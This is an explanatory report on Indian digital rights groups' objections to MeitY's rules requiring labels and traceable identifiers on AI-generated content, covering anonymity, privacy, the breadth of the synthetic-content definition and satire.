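# Indian digital rights groups' objections to traceable identifiers on AI-generated content

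## The groups, the ministry's texts and what an identifier would record

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has been trying since 2024 to make AI-generated content carry a permanent mark of its origin. It sent two advisory letters to online platforms in March 2024, proposed binding rules in October 2025 and issued the final rules in February 2026. The ministry is mainly worried about deepfakes, which are forged pictures, recordings or videos that pass for a real person. Several digital rights groups share that worry but object to the ministry's remedy, citing anonymity, privacy, compelled speech, the breadth of the rules and the ministry's power to make them. Much of the argument about anonymity is over whether the wording of the rules means the mark would lead back to the person who made a file or only to the software that person used.

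### The groups

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), in New Delhi, grew out of India's 2015 net neutrality campaign. It answers government consultations, files right-to-information requests and supports court cases. Foreign organisations also draw on its analysis. For example, Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) quotes IFF on Sahyog, the government's portal for takedown notices. SFLC.in is a legal not-for-profit in Delhi whose lawyers litigate, advise people in trouble over online speech and comment on draft laws.

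WITNESS and IT for Change also filed comments on the 2025 proposal. WITNESS is an international group that helps people use video to defend human rights. It runs a service that analyses suspected deepfakes, and it has worked on the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, an industry-backed format for recording how a file was made. IT for Change is an Indian non-profit that works on technology and social justice. It wants more regulation of AI companies than the ministry proposed.

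### Intermediaries, safe harbour and free speech

All of the ministry's texts rely on the legal status of the *intermediary*. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. The Act's list includes telecom companies, web hosts, search engines and cyber cafes.

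Suppose a user posts a forged video in which a shopkeeper confesses to cheating customers. The shopkeeper can sue the user for defamation. Whether the shopkeeper can also hold the platform liable depends on section 79 of the Act, which SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* quotes at length. An intermediary is not liable for what others post if it plays a passive role (for example, it does not select or modify the content) and observes "due diligence". This protection is called the *safe harbour*. The IT Rules of 2021 specify what due diligence requires.

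So when the ministry adds a duty to the Rules, it adds a condition to the safe harbour. A platform that fails to label a video loses that protection, and the shopkeeper can then try to hold it liable under the ordinary law, though the failure to label is not itself defamation. A company that hosts hundreds of millions of posts therefore has a strong reason to comply, and to do more than the Rules require when in doubt.

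Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian Constitution gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) lets the state restrict that freedom by law if the restriction is reasonable and serves one of eight interests: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence. The list does not include falsehood as such or the use of a computer to make a picture. If a rule covers both a forged confession, which easily falls under defamation, and a retouched holiday photograph, which falls under none of the eight interests, the state has to justify the rule for both.

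### Labels, identifiers and provenance

People in this dispute often use "labelling" to mean several things. A *visible label* is a notice that a viewer can see or hear. An *identifier* is metadata (data stored in the file alongside the picture or sound) or a code that software reads. The ministry wants the identifier to be permanent, with nobody allowed to remove it. *Provenance* is a fuller record of how content was made and edited.

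An activist might add AI-translated speech to a phone video of a village meeting. A label on the video might read "AI-generated", which would be misleading because the meeting took place. An identifier might decode to the name of the translation app. A provenance record could show that a camera captured the footage and that a translation tool later replaced the sound. None of these needs to include the activist's name, though a careless or deliberate design could put it in all three.

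WITNESS (2025) centred its submission on this last possibility. It wants provenance that protects privacy, and it cited California's AB 853, a 2025 law to which it had contributed. By WITNESS's account, the law requires AI developers, large platforms and camera makers to support data about the system that made or altered a file, with safeguards for personal provenance data. The Indian texts differ from one another on a similar distinction between system data and personal data.

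### The identifier clause, three times over

The ministry's first attempt came in a letter of 1 March 2024, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Most of the outcry at the time concerned another paragraph, which told companies to get government permission before offering untested AI models in India. The identifier clause drew less attention. It applied where an intermediary's software lets people create or modify text, audio or video that "may be used potentially as misinformation or deepfake". Such content was to carry a label or "permanent unique metadata or identifier" that could be used to do one of two things:

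- identify that somebody had made or modified the content with the intermediary's computer resource; or
- identify the user of the software, the intermediary, and "the creator or first originator of such misinformation or deepfake".

Read literally, the "or" between the two let a company satisfy the ministry with a mark that identified only its own product. But Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan (2024), a law firm, took the advisories to call for marks capable of identifying an originator. The firm also noted that the phrase "first originator" came from rule 4(2), an existing provision that lets the authorities order certain large platforms to identify the first originator of a piece of information. The advisory extended that idea to intermediaries in general. It also removed the need to wait for an order about a particular message, as rule 4(2) requires, because an embedded mark would be in the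 file from the start, whether or not anyone ever had reason to trace it.

A fortnight later, on 15 March, the ministry replaced the letter and dropped the permission requirement. The mark still had to show that the content came from the intermediary's computer resource, and the ministry added a sentence about later edits. If a user makes changes, the metadata should enable identification of "such user or computer resource that has effected such change", as quoted in MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024). Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* (2024) gives the sentence in nearly the same words.

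Sources disagree on whether the ministry's new letter still referred to the first originator. MyInd reported that the ministry had dropped the phrase. According to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a law firm's briefing, the ministry kept the first creator or originator and added the person who made a change. The sentence that both news outlets quote supports MyInd's account, as does Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's side-by-side comparison of the two letters, although that firm's own commentary on the new letter still mentions the first originator. The ministry probably replaced the originator with the person who made a change.

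This retreat did less to protect anonymity than it appears to. An activist who crops a leaked clip or blurs a face in it is still a user who has effected a change. The alternative, "computer resource", may not protect anonymity either. In the IT Act the term covers hardware and networks as well as software, so it could mean a photo-editing program that millions of people use or one particular laptop.

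MeitY's draft of 22 October 2025, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, has no such sentence. It requires a mark that makes it possible to "immediately identify" content as synthetic and as coming from "the computer resource of the intermediary". The clause no longer mentions users, editors or originators.

| Text | What the mark should make identifiable | Where it points |
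|---|---|---|
| Advisory of 1 March 2024 | The intermediary's computer resource, or else the user, the intermediary and the "creator or first originator" | To a tool or to a person |
| Advisory of 15 March 2024 | The intermediary's computer resource and, after an edit, the "user or computer resource" responsible | To a tool; for edits, to a person or a tool |
| Draft rules of 22 October 2025 | The intermediary's computer resource | To a tool |

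The 2025 draft therefore does not require the creator's name on every file, and critics who say it does have the wrong document. One reason the worry persists is the word "unique", which the ministry carried over into the draft without specifying what the mark should be unique to. The draft permits a single code for every picture from an image generator, which would identify only the generator. It also permits a separate serial number for each picture, which the company could match to an account if it keeps logs. Anyone able to compel the company to disclose that match could then learn the name.

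The other is a separate clause of the same draft, which would make "information" in several existing rules include synthetic content when that information is used for an unlawful act. Those rules include rule 4(2), the first-originator rule, so a person could still be traced through this clause even though the identifier clause no longer refers to them.

### What the October 2025 draft required, and why

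The draft covered *synthetically generated information* (SGI), roughly anything a computer has made or altered so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". It imposed duties at three points in the content's life.

An intermediary offering a tool that can create or alter SGI would have to ensure that every item carried the mark, which had to cover at least ten percent of the picture or play through the first ten percent of a recording. The intermediary also could not enable anyone to change, suppress or remove the mark. Users would have to declare whether their content was SGI before posting it on a *significant social media intermediary* (one with more than five million registered users in India). The platform would have to check that declaration by "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" and label any content that turned out to be synthetic. A platform that knowingly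 permitted unmarked SGI, or "failed to act upon" it, would count as having failed in due diligence.

The chain works best when every company in it cooperates. For example, a student makes a clip in a commercial app, the app marks it, the student ticks a box declaring it AI-generated, and the video site confirms the declaration. But Nishith Desai Associates (2025), a law firm, read the marking duty as covering only content made with the intermediary's own tool, and found no penalty in the draft for a user who declares falsely. If someone makes a forgery with a freely downloadable model on a home computer, no intermediary marks it, so identifying it depends on the user's voluntary declaration and the platform's detection software.

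The marking clause lets a company choose between a label and embedded metadata, but then requires whichever it picks to be "visibly displayed or made audible". Metadata is neither visible nor audible unless software displays it, so the clause leaves companies almost no choice. Nishith Desai Associates suggested restoring the choice, with visible labels for high-risk content and machine-readable marks for the rest.

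The ministry argued in an explanatory note that generative AI can produce "convincing falsehoods" (quoted in Metro Vaartha's *Govt proposes tighter rules for AI-content, deepfakes*), which people can use to spread misinformation, damage reputations, manipulate elections or commit financial fraud. A summary in Mondaq's *Drafting deepfake defences* adds the impersonation of public figures. The ministry presented the draft as a clear legal basis for labelling, traceability and accountability. In August 2026, when the rules were in force, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, likewise told parliament that labels and "traceable metadata" let users recognise synthetic material and so prevent deception, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

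These reasons support some kinds of mark more than others. A visible label plausibly helps a voter who might otherwise believe a forged speech. It does little for a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual video, since the injury is the same when everyone knows the video is fake. An identifier that points to a tool would mostly help investigators, because police could use it to find out which company to approach. That is a respectable reason to have one, and it is also why privacy advocates care about what the company has on file.

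### The timetable and what each group asked for

The ministry first allowed comments until 6 November 2025, fifteen days after publishing the draft. IFF asked for more time, and the deadline moved to 13 November, the date Aryan (2025) reported in *AI content norms unimplementable*. The ministry notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February (SCC Online, *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance*, 2026).

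On 30 March the ministry published another set of draft amendments, and on 21 April, with that consultation still open, it added a proposal on labels. The final rules required "prominent visibility"; the new wording, quoted by ThePrint, would require the label to stay clearly visible "throughout the duration of the content". Comments closed on 7 May. The 2024 advisories may also matter again. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) treats the second of them as non-binding, but in August 2026 an official told Hindustan Times (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026) that the ministry might separately introduce a proposed rule requiring intermediaries to comply with its advisories.

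On the October 2025 draft, the groups' requests were these:

- IFF called the aim legitimate and asked the ministry to withdraw the draft and write a new, rights-respecting framework.
- SFLC.in called the aim "commendable" and the solution "impractical and overbroad", and wanted grounded, targeted regulation in its place.
- WITNESS preferred a dedicated law on AI transparency and, failing that, asked for five revisions, among them a narrower definition and a flexible visible mark linked to privacy-respecting provenance data.
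- IT for Change asked the ministry to deny safe harbour to services that generate content and to regulate them under a separate AI law.

This report takes IFF's position from CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025* (2025), which summarizes the group's first statement, and from a statement by IFF's founder, Apar Gupta, that WITNESS published in support. Gupta said that withdrawal "does not mean abandoning the field".

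The groups are not united against identifiers. IT for Change (2025) wants its separate law to mandate labels, metadata and identifiers, along with risk assessments and audits. SFLC.in cited an Election Commission advisory of 24 October 2025 as the stronger model. That advisory requires political parties to keep internal records of their AI-generated campaign material, including who created it. SFLC.in can evidently accept a record that names a person when the person works for a party's campaign and the record stays in the party's files.

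## Anonymity, privacy and surveillance

The groups' objection about anonymity depends on four premises, which they rarely set out in order:

1. The identifier stays with the file as people copy and share it.
2. Someone can link the identifier to a user's account.
3. The state or a private complainant can obtain that link.
4. People who know this will say less.

If any of the first three claims is false, the mark does not identify anyone. The fourth could still be true, because people may stay silent for fear of being identified even if the mark does not identify them.

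### Whether the mark survives

An identifier can be stored in a file's metadata or in a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata. Watermarks are harder to remove, but software can do it. SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) makes both points and adds that Meta had raised the problem with the government's committee on deepfakes. Meta would benefit from lighter duties, but anyone with a phone can check the claim about screenshots.

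The ministry softened its final rules, which require permanent metadata or a similar mechanism only "to the extent technically feasible". In its *Initial Statement on the 2026 SGI Rules* (2026), SFLC.in welcomed that limit but objected that the ministry demands permanence without prescribing a standard for it. The ban on removal also applies to companies and not to users, so a user who takes a screenshot does not breach it. As Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) describes it, intermediaries may not enable anyone to remove or suppress the mark on their platforms. The ministry's FAQ, copied in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, gives an "export without metadata" button as an example of what an app may not offer.

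Critics object both that a screenshot can defeat the identifiers and that the identifiers threaten privacy. These objections are compatible because they concern different people. A careful forger uses software that adds no identifier, or strips it out. According to CADE, IFF argued that determined bad actors would not comply with the 2025 draft and ordinary users would carry the burden. For example, a nurse who uses a phone app to add a synthetic voice to a video about hospital conditions probably doesn't know about metadata, and would post the file as exported, with any identifier intact.

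This answer is limited because many abusers are careless too. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate in a popular app is no better at removing metadata than the nurse. When a repost strips the mark, it also makes the nurse a little safer. The mark mostly identifies careless people, so the disagreement is about whether finding the abusers among them justifies exposing the whistleblowers.

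A mark can also mislead, because metadata "can be stripped or spoofed", according to Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next*. The final rules do not require cryptographic signing, a mathematical seal that breaks when somebody alters the data. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) points out that without signing, nobody can tell whether the metadata is still the original. Someone could copy the identifying code from a stranger's holiday clip into a forgery, and an investigator who trusted the code would suspect the stranger.

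### From a code to an account

Like the 2025 draft, the final rules require a code that identifies the tool, and they let the company decide whether that code is unique to a file, a user or the whole product. Even a company that logs a separate code for each file can name a person only if it has details that identify the account's owner, such as a phone number or payment card.

Other rules make it more likely that the records exist. SFLC.in reads the IT Rules as requiring intermediaries to keep user data for at least 180 days after its original purpose has ended, whether or not the user consents. A journalist who deletes an account the day after publishing may therefore stay in the company's records for six months. SFLC.in also worries that platforms will link identity documents to accounts and that a registry of users will follow. The 2026 rules require neither, but SFLC.in is predicting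 how companies will behave once they expect to have to identify people.

Police can already ask a video site who posted a clip. A traceable identifier gives them a second way to find that person. Suppose a nurse posts a hospital video from a throwaway account but pays for the AI app by card. The account doesn't reveal who the nurse is, but the identifier leads police to the app company, whose payment records can. WITNESS objects that the rules contain no protection against this kind of linking, and that nothing stops a government from compelling companies to do it.

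### How the state could obtain the link

The easiest way to trace an identifier to a user is to order the company behind the tool to disclose the information. Under Rule 3(1)(j) of the IT Rules, an intermediary must supply information within 72 hours when an authorised government agency requests it in writing for purposes such as verifying identity or investigating offences. The rule does not require a judge's approval.

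Rule 4(2), the narrower first-originator rule, covers significant social media intermediaries that mainly provide messaging, such as WhatsApp. A court, or an official with interception powers under section 69 of the IT Act, can order the service to identify whoever first sent a message in India. The order must concern an offence that carries at least five years in prison and is on a list that includes threats to state security and public order, rape and child sexual abuse material. Nobody may issue an order if a less intrusive method would work, and the service does not have to reveal the message's contents.

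The government defended the rule in 2021 as a tool against "very serious offenses", quoted in Tech Observer's *WhatsApp moves Delhi High Court to challenge new IT rules* (2021). EFF's *Joint Submission IT Rules Amendments* (2022) counters that administrative authorities as well as courts can issue the orders, and that the categories of offence are open-ended.

The 2025 draft explicitly extended rule 4(2), under which authorities can seek the first sender of a message, to synthetically generated information, and the final rules kept a general clause with the same effect. The Internet Freedom Foundation saw this as a danger to encrypted communications, and WITNESS asked the ministry to delete the clause as "unnecessary and risky". "Unnecessary" is probably the better criticism, because the IT Act's definition of "information" already includes images and sound, so the authorities could have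 sought the first sender of a forged video before the amendment.

WhatsApp's challenge to rule 4(2) has been before the Delhi High Court since May 2021. The company says that tracing messages would break its end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. At a hearing in April 2024, the judges asked whether any other country had such a rule. WhatsApp's lawyer said none did, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The company also warned that it would leave India if forced to break encryption. Editorji's *WhatsApp's big warning* (2024) reports that the court acknowledged the importance of privacy but spoke of balancing it against problems such as communal violence. The court postponed the case to 14 August 2024 while it waited for related petitions from other courts.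 Amnesty International (2026) still listed the case among those on the IT Rules in April 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether rule 4(2) is valid.

A victory for WhatsApp would not settle whether AI content can be traced, because an embedded code works without the messaging service's help. If a member of an encrypted group gives the police a video and the code has survived, the police can read it and go to the company that made the AI tool. The ministry could present this as the less intrusive method that the authorities are supposed to prefer under rule 4(2).

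### Disclosure to a complainant

The final rules added a route to identifying users that was not in the 2025 draft, so nobody had the chance to comment on it. Rule 3(1)(ca)(ii)(III) concerns only the kinds of SGI that the rules prohibit, including non-consensual intimate images, false documents, and depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive. Companies that offer the tools must warn users what breaking these prohibitions "may lead to". *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) quotes the notified text, which lists among the consequences identifying the user and disclosing their identity to the complainant, "in accordance with applicable law". The complainant must be a victim or someone acting for a victim.

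The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) says the rule "mandates" disclosure and bypasses the courts, in a statement printed in full in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). But WITNESS reads the rule as allowing platforms to disclose.

The wording better supports WITNESS's reading, since "may lead to" does not express a duty and the clause appears in a list of warnings to users. IFF's best support is the next clause, 3(1)(cb), which requires a company that learns of a violation to take "expeditious and appropriate action", including the measures on that list. A company afraid of losing its safe harbour might treat disclosure as expected, though "appropriate" leaves it a choice. The ministry's FAQ, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*,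 is more restrictive, allowing disclosure only "where required under applicable law" and with due process. The ministry's *Corrigenda* (2026) to the notification corrected references to a criminal statute but did not change the disclosure clause.

IFF overstates the rule, but its underlying complaint holds up. The text does not require a court order or a criminal investigation. "In accordance with applicable law" could mean that a platform may disclose a name only when another law requires it, or that it may do so whenever no law forbids it. The FAQ suggests the first reading, but by its own terms it is not binding. WITNESS adds that the platform does not have to notify the user or hear the user's side first, and that the rule sets no clear standard for checking whether the complainant is a victim.

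### A blurred face under each text

Suppose a journalist films a factory worker describing unsafe conditions, uses an AI tool to blur the worker's face, and posts the video from an anonymous account. Under every version, the video site could identify the journalist from any records it has. The table shows what the identifier clauses add.

| Text | Does the tool have to mark the video? | Who could use the mark to find the journalist? |
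|---|---|---|
| Advisory of 1 March 2024 | Only if the video might serve as misinformation or a deepfake | Anyone who can read it, if the company chose a mark that names the user |
| Advisory of 15 March 2024 | On the same condition | Anyone who can read it, if the mark names the user who made the edit |
| Draft rules of October 2025 | Probably, since software altered a video that still looks authentic | The tool's company, if it keeps logs, and whoever can compel it to share them |
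| Final rules of February 2026 | No, according to the ministry's FAQ | Nobody, if the tool adds no mark |
| Draft changes of spring 2026 | No, on the same basis | Nobody, unless a new advisory revives the 2024 wording |

The final rules are clearly better for this journalist because they exclude good-faith editing that does not materially change the content's meaning, and MeitY lists blurring faces and number plates as examples of what is not SGI. The spring 2026 proposals concern how long a visible label stays on screen, which does not affect anonymity. But a further proposal would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, and SFLC.in warned that a future advisory on AI could then become binding without going through Parliament.

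Some documentary makers replace a source's face with a computer-generated one, because a blur hides the person's expression. The new face is meant to look like a real person, so the video is probably synthetically generated information (SGI), and the tool has to label it and, where feasible, embed an identifier. The owner of a factory shown in the video might then complain that it "falsely depicts" what happened and ask for the name of whoever made it. The complaint ought to fail if the interview took place and the label is accurate, but the platform would decide, possibly without hearing from the journalist.

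### Whether people would say less

WITNESS and SFLC.in base their argument for a chilling effect on incentives and give no counts of people who stopped posting. Rahul P., a research fellow at the National Law School in Bengaluru, also argues that persistent metadata, combined with proactive monitoring, could undermine free expression and privacy.

There is some reason to believe them. Companies must include the disclosure clause in a warning to everyone who uses their AI tools, so the nurse and the journalist will see it as well as the abuser. Press coverage may also make the danger sound greater than it is. According to NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* (2026), the law aims to make every AI creation "traceable to its very roots". Someone who reads that will probably not find out that the code only has to identify an app.

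Deepfakes also silence people. A woman who expects strangers to turn her photographs into pornography may leave social media, and a rule that deters those strangers could bring her back. Nobody in this dispute has measured whether requiring traceable identifiers would silence more people than it would bring back.

### The case for tracing, and the Puttaswamy test

The ministry considers a visible label insufficient because people can crop it out, whereas embedded data gives investigators evidence they can use afterwards. Victims have a strong interest in identifying the creator, because removing a fake sexual video does not stop that person from making another, and a victim who wants to sue needs a name. In July 2025 the Madras High Court directed the ministry to explain what a girl should do when someone spreads intimate images of her without consent. MeitY responded with *SOP NCII* (2025),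 a procedure for victims. IFF also takes this harm seriously, and in February 2026 it filed a *Submission by IFF on the Case of Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026) with the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

Indian courts would weigh these interests under *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *WhatsApp Challenges IT Rules 2021 Traceability Clause* describes the test as one of legality, necessity and proportionality. An intrusion must have a basis in law, be necessary for a legitimate aim, and go no further than that aim warrants. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul's separate opinion added procedural guarantees against abuse.

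WhatsApp argues that rule 4(2) fails at the first step because no Act of Parliament expressly requires services to identify first originators on encrypted platforms. A critic could make the same argument about identifiers in AI content. Preventing fraud and sexual abuse is a legitimate aim, as IFF accepts.

Whether the identifier requirement is necessary and proportionate depends on the kind of code a company uses. A single code for everything a tool produces would probably meet both tests, since it helps software recognise synthetic content and reveals almost nothing about the user. A separate code for each file helps find the maker but gives the viewer no more information, so the ministry would have to defend it as an investigative power over everyone who uses an AI tool, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Such a power needs limits on who may consult the logs and for which offences.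 The identifier clause lacks the list of offences and the preference for less intrusive methods that Rule 4(2), for all its faults, includes.

Disclosure to complainants is harder to justify because a court order is an obvious alternative. Indian courts already direct platforms to reveal account details in suits against unknown defendants. The 2026 rules also require companies to preserve evidence when they suspend an account, so the evidence should still be available when a judge decides. Going to court takes time and may mean paying a lawyer, which is a serious burden for a victim whose abuser is still active. Faster court procedures would reduce that burden without leaving the decision to the platform. If judges adopt the FAQ's reading that another law has to require the disclosure, most of the constitutional problem goes away.

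### Provenance without personal data

WITNESS does not object to permanent marks as such. The clause it drafted for the ministry in 2025 would allow invisible watermarks and fingerprints that resist removal. The mark would contain what WITNESS calls a "recipe", a description of the process and tools behind the content. It would identify the creator or user only with that person's "explicit and informed consent". The Indian identifier, by contrast, would name the company's tool but not describe what the tool did.

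WITNESS recommends, with conditions, C2PA's Content Credentials, a technical format that records each edit and secures the record with a cryptographic signature. The group describes the standard as compatible with respect for rights "through data minimization", so implementers have to leave out unnecessary data. Even without a name, a detailed edit record might identify a journalist through a time, a place and an unusual combination of tools. In its work on the European Union's code of practice for AI transparency, WITNESS has argued that provenance data should not contain personally identifiable information by default and that rights-holders should control any that it does contain.

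C2PA lets an editor redact some entries from a file's metadata, and a journalist may want to delete a location this way before publishing. This is hard to reconcile with the Indian ban on removal, because an Indian app that offered redaction might be enabling the "suppression" of metadata. WITNESS says there would be no lawful basis for redacting data that identifies someone. This is too strong for a user working with private software, since the ban applies to intermediaries, but it may well be true of the apps that most people use.

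WITNESS's 2025 clause also leaves a gap, because a fingerprint that contains no personal data can still match an entry in a company's log. Keeping names out of the file protects a journalist from a stranger who inspects it, but not from an agency that can demand the log. To close the gap, the rules would also have to limit the logs, for example by letting companies delete them quickly, but the 180-day retention rule works against this.

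The Election Commission's advisory of 24 October 2025, which SFLC.in praised, requires parties, candidates and their campaign managers to label synthetic campaign material. They must also take down, within three hours of a report, anything that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent. Voters see the label, but the designer's name stays in the party's internal records unless someone with authority asks for it. This arrangement suits campaigns because they are public organisations that answer for what they publish. It would not help with a forged speech from an anonymous supporter, since no party would have a record of who made it.

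## The breadth of the definition, satire and compelled labels

The definition of synthetically generated information (SGI) in the October 2025 draft determined how much content, and therefore how many people, the labelling and identifier requirements would affect. IFF, SFLC.in, WITNESS and Tattle, a technology group that studies misinformation in India, all thought the definition was too broad.

### What the 2025 definition covered

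The draft, reproduced in WITNESS (2025), defined SGI as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

"Algorithmically" excludes almost nothing, because all software runs on algorithms, including a brightness slider. "Modified" has no minimum, so a tiny change counts, and "information" in the IT Act includes text. The remaining condition is that the content appears authentic or true, even if it is. Oddly for a rule against deception, a genuine wedding photograph therefore becomes SGI once somebody lightens it, while a cartoon of a minister riding a rocket does not.

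The groups gave many examples of harmless content the definition would cover. SFLC.in listed editing, enhancing and upscaling, as well as rewriting or summarising text. Tattle added social media filters, music remixes and text run through an AI spell-checker, and expected that most online content would need a label. WITNESS was concerned about captioning and translation, which journalists and artists with little money increasingly do with AI. IFF's list, as CADE summarises it, included satire, parody, remix videos and harmless image edits.

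Most of these examples fit the definition's wording. But SFLC.in overstated its breadth by saying it included every case where a computer had any role, since content also had to look authentic or true. IFF was therefore right that the definition covered realistic satire, but wrong that it covered obvious satire.

WITNESS proposed limiting the definition to processes that "materially influence the content's form or meaning" and that are intended, or reasonably likely, to mislead people about its origin or authenticity. Tattle instead proposed requiring labels only on content that is entirely AI-generated, because it thinks any threshold for modified content will be arbitrary.

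Tattle's definition is easier for a company to apply, but it leaves out some of the worst deepfakes, such as those that put a classmate's face on existing pornographic footage, because they modify a real video. Tattle answers that criminal law already covers this abuse and that the problem is enforcement, including police stations without clear procedures for digital evidence and delays at forensic laboratories. WITNESS's definition fits the harm better, but a photo app cannot know what its user intends and would have to guess who might be misled.

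### What the final rules changed

The ministry accepted much of this criticism. The February 2026 definition covers only audio, visual and audio-visual content that appears "real, authentic or true", as quoted in Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. The content must also depict a person or event in a way that is, or people are likely to perceive as, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event", according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. AI-written text is no longer SGI, although the older rules on unlawful text still apply to it.

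The ministry also added three exemptions:

- **Editing:** routine or good-faith work such as formatting, transcription and compression. LawStreet Journal also lists colour adjustment and noise reduction.
- **Documents:** good-faith preparation of documents, educational material and research outputs, so long as the result is not a false record.
- **Access and clarity:** translation, accessibility features and improvements in clarity or searchability. King Stubb & Kasiva's *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the exemptions depend on good faith and on the absence of material distortion.

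The table applies both definitions to five cases.

| Case | October 2025 draft | February 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| A photo that a phone retouches automatically | SGI, because software altered it and it looks authentic | Not SGI if the phone only corrected things like colour and noise |
| Archive footage that someone has upscaled | SGI, for the same reason | Probably not SGI, unless the software invented something material |
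| An AI summary of a text | Probably SGI, because "information" includes text | Not SGI |
| An obvious cartoon parody | Not SGI, because it does not look authentic | Not SGI, because nobody would mistake it for a real person |
| A realistic parody in a politician's cloned voice | SGI, with a ten percent label | SGI, with a prominent label and an identifier, and prohibited if it is "likely to deceive" |

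The exemptions deal well with ordinary versions of the first two cases. They are less clear when software adds something that the camera did not record. Some phones can replace a blinking face in a group photo with the same person's face from another frame, which hardly matters at a birthday party but might matter in a photograph of a police line-up. Upscaling software also adds estimated detail, so if a historian uses it to sharpen a face in footage of a riot, the new face may resemble somebody who was not there. Labelling the line-up photograph and the riot footage seems right, since the label would tell the viewer something useful.

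The summary could also become SGI if a synthetic voice reads it aloud, because the exclusion for text does not cover audio. The accessibility exemption would probably apply to an app for blind readers, but a news channel with an artificial presenter would have a weaker claim to it.

The ministry confirmed in an FAQ published the day after the rules that people need not label AI-assisted work that adds clarity or makes technical changes without misrepresentation, as reported in ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*.

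### The ten percent label

The ministry also dropped the draft's fixed label size of ten percent. On a video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a label that size would equal a band 108 pixels high across the full width. If the notice on a recording had to fill the first tenth, an hour-long audiobook with a synthetic narrator would need a six-minute notice, and a ten-second voice note would have one second, barely long enough to say "AI-generated".

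WITNESS called the requirement impractical and inaccessible, and suggested a marker at the start or in an accompanying notice. The final rules instead require labelling that "ensures prominent visibility", according to the notification quoted in Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026). This gives designers more freedom but makes it less certain how small a label may be.

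### The groups' verdicts on the final rules

SFLC.in welcomed the exemptions for text and good-faith use. Its *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) also praised the ministry for separating lawful from unlawful SGI and for "strictly defining" the unlawful categories. But SFLC.in opposed other parts of the rules, including disclosure of users' identities to complainants.

WITNESS got part of what it had asked for, since its own draft had exempted translation, captioning and assisted editing and had not required a fixed overlay. It still concluded that the rules build enforcement on the "wrong foundation".

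IFF was harsher, calling the final rules a "regression" from a draft it already wanted withdrawn, in a statement that NewsClick printed. Its reasons included shorter takedown deadlines and new prohibitions that nobody had been able to comment on. One prohibits SGI that results in a false document or electronic record, and another prohibits SGI that falsely depicts a person or event "in a manner that is likely to deceive". IFF considers the first vague and the second broad enough to cover satire, parody, political commentary and art. Both prohibitions are among the categories that SFLC.in had called strictly defined.

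Neither group is entirely right. "Regression" is a fair description of the prohibitions but a poor one of the definition, because the rules now require labels on much less content than the draft would have. IFF's worry about false documents is probably the smaller one. A film-maker might use AI to make a fictional court order as a prop, but Indian criminal law treats making a false document as an offence only when the person acts dishonestly or fraudulently. If judges interpret "false document" the same way in the rules, the rules would not prohibit the prop.

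### Satire and "likely to deceive"

The cartoon parody is a little safer than it was. The draft, read carefully, already excluded it, and the new requirement that content be indistinguishable from a real person or event makes that exclusion much harder to dispute.

The cloned-voice parody is in a worse position overall. Suppose a comedian makes a recording in which a chief minister's cloned voice makes an absurd promise about potholes. The comedian benefits from the more flexible label, but the recording misrepresents what a real person said, and none of the three exemptions mentions satire. If a platform decides that the recording is likely to deceive, it is prohibited even if it is labelled. Companies that offer AI tools must also take technical measures against prohibited content, so the voice app may block the comedian from making the recording at all.

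A clear label is the comedian's best defence, since listeners who know the voice is artificial are unlikely to believe the promise. This defence is imperfect because someone else may repost the recording without the label. The rules also leave open whether the test is an attentive listener or a distracted one.

*Kunal Kamra v. Union of India* suggests how a court might approach this. Kamra, a comedian who mocks the government, challenged a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules. The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that an official fact-checking unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". Kamra argued that satire exaggerates and distorts by design, so an official fact-checker could always find something false in it.

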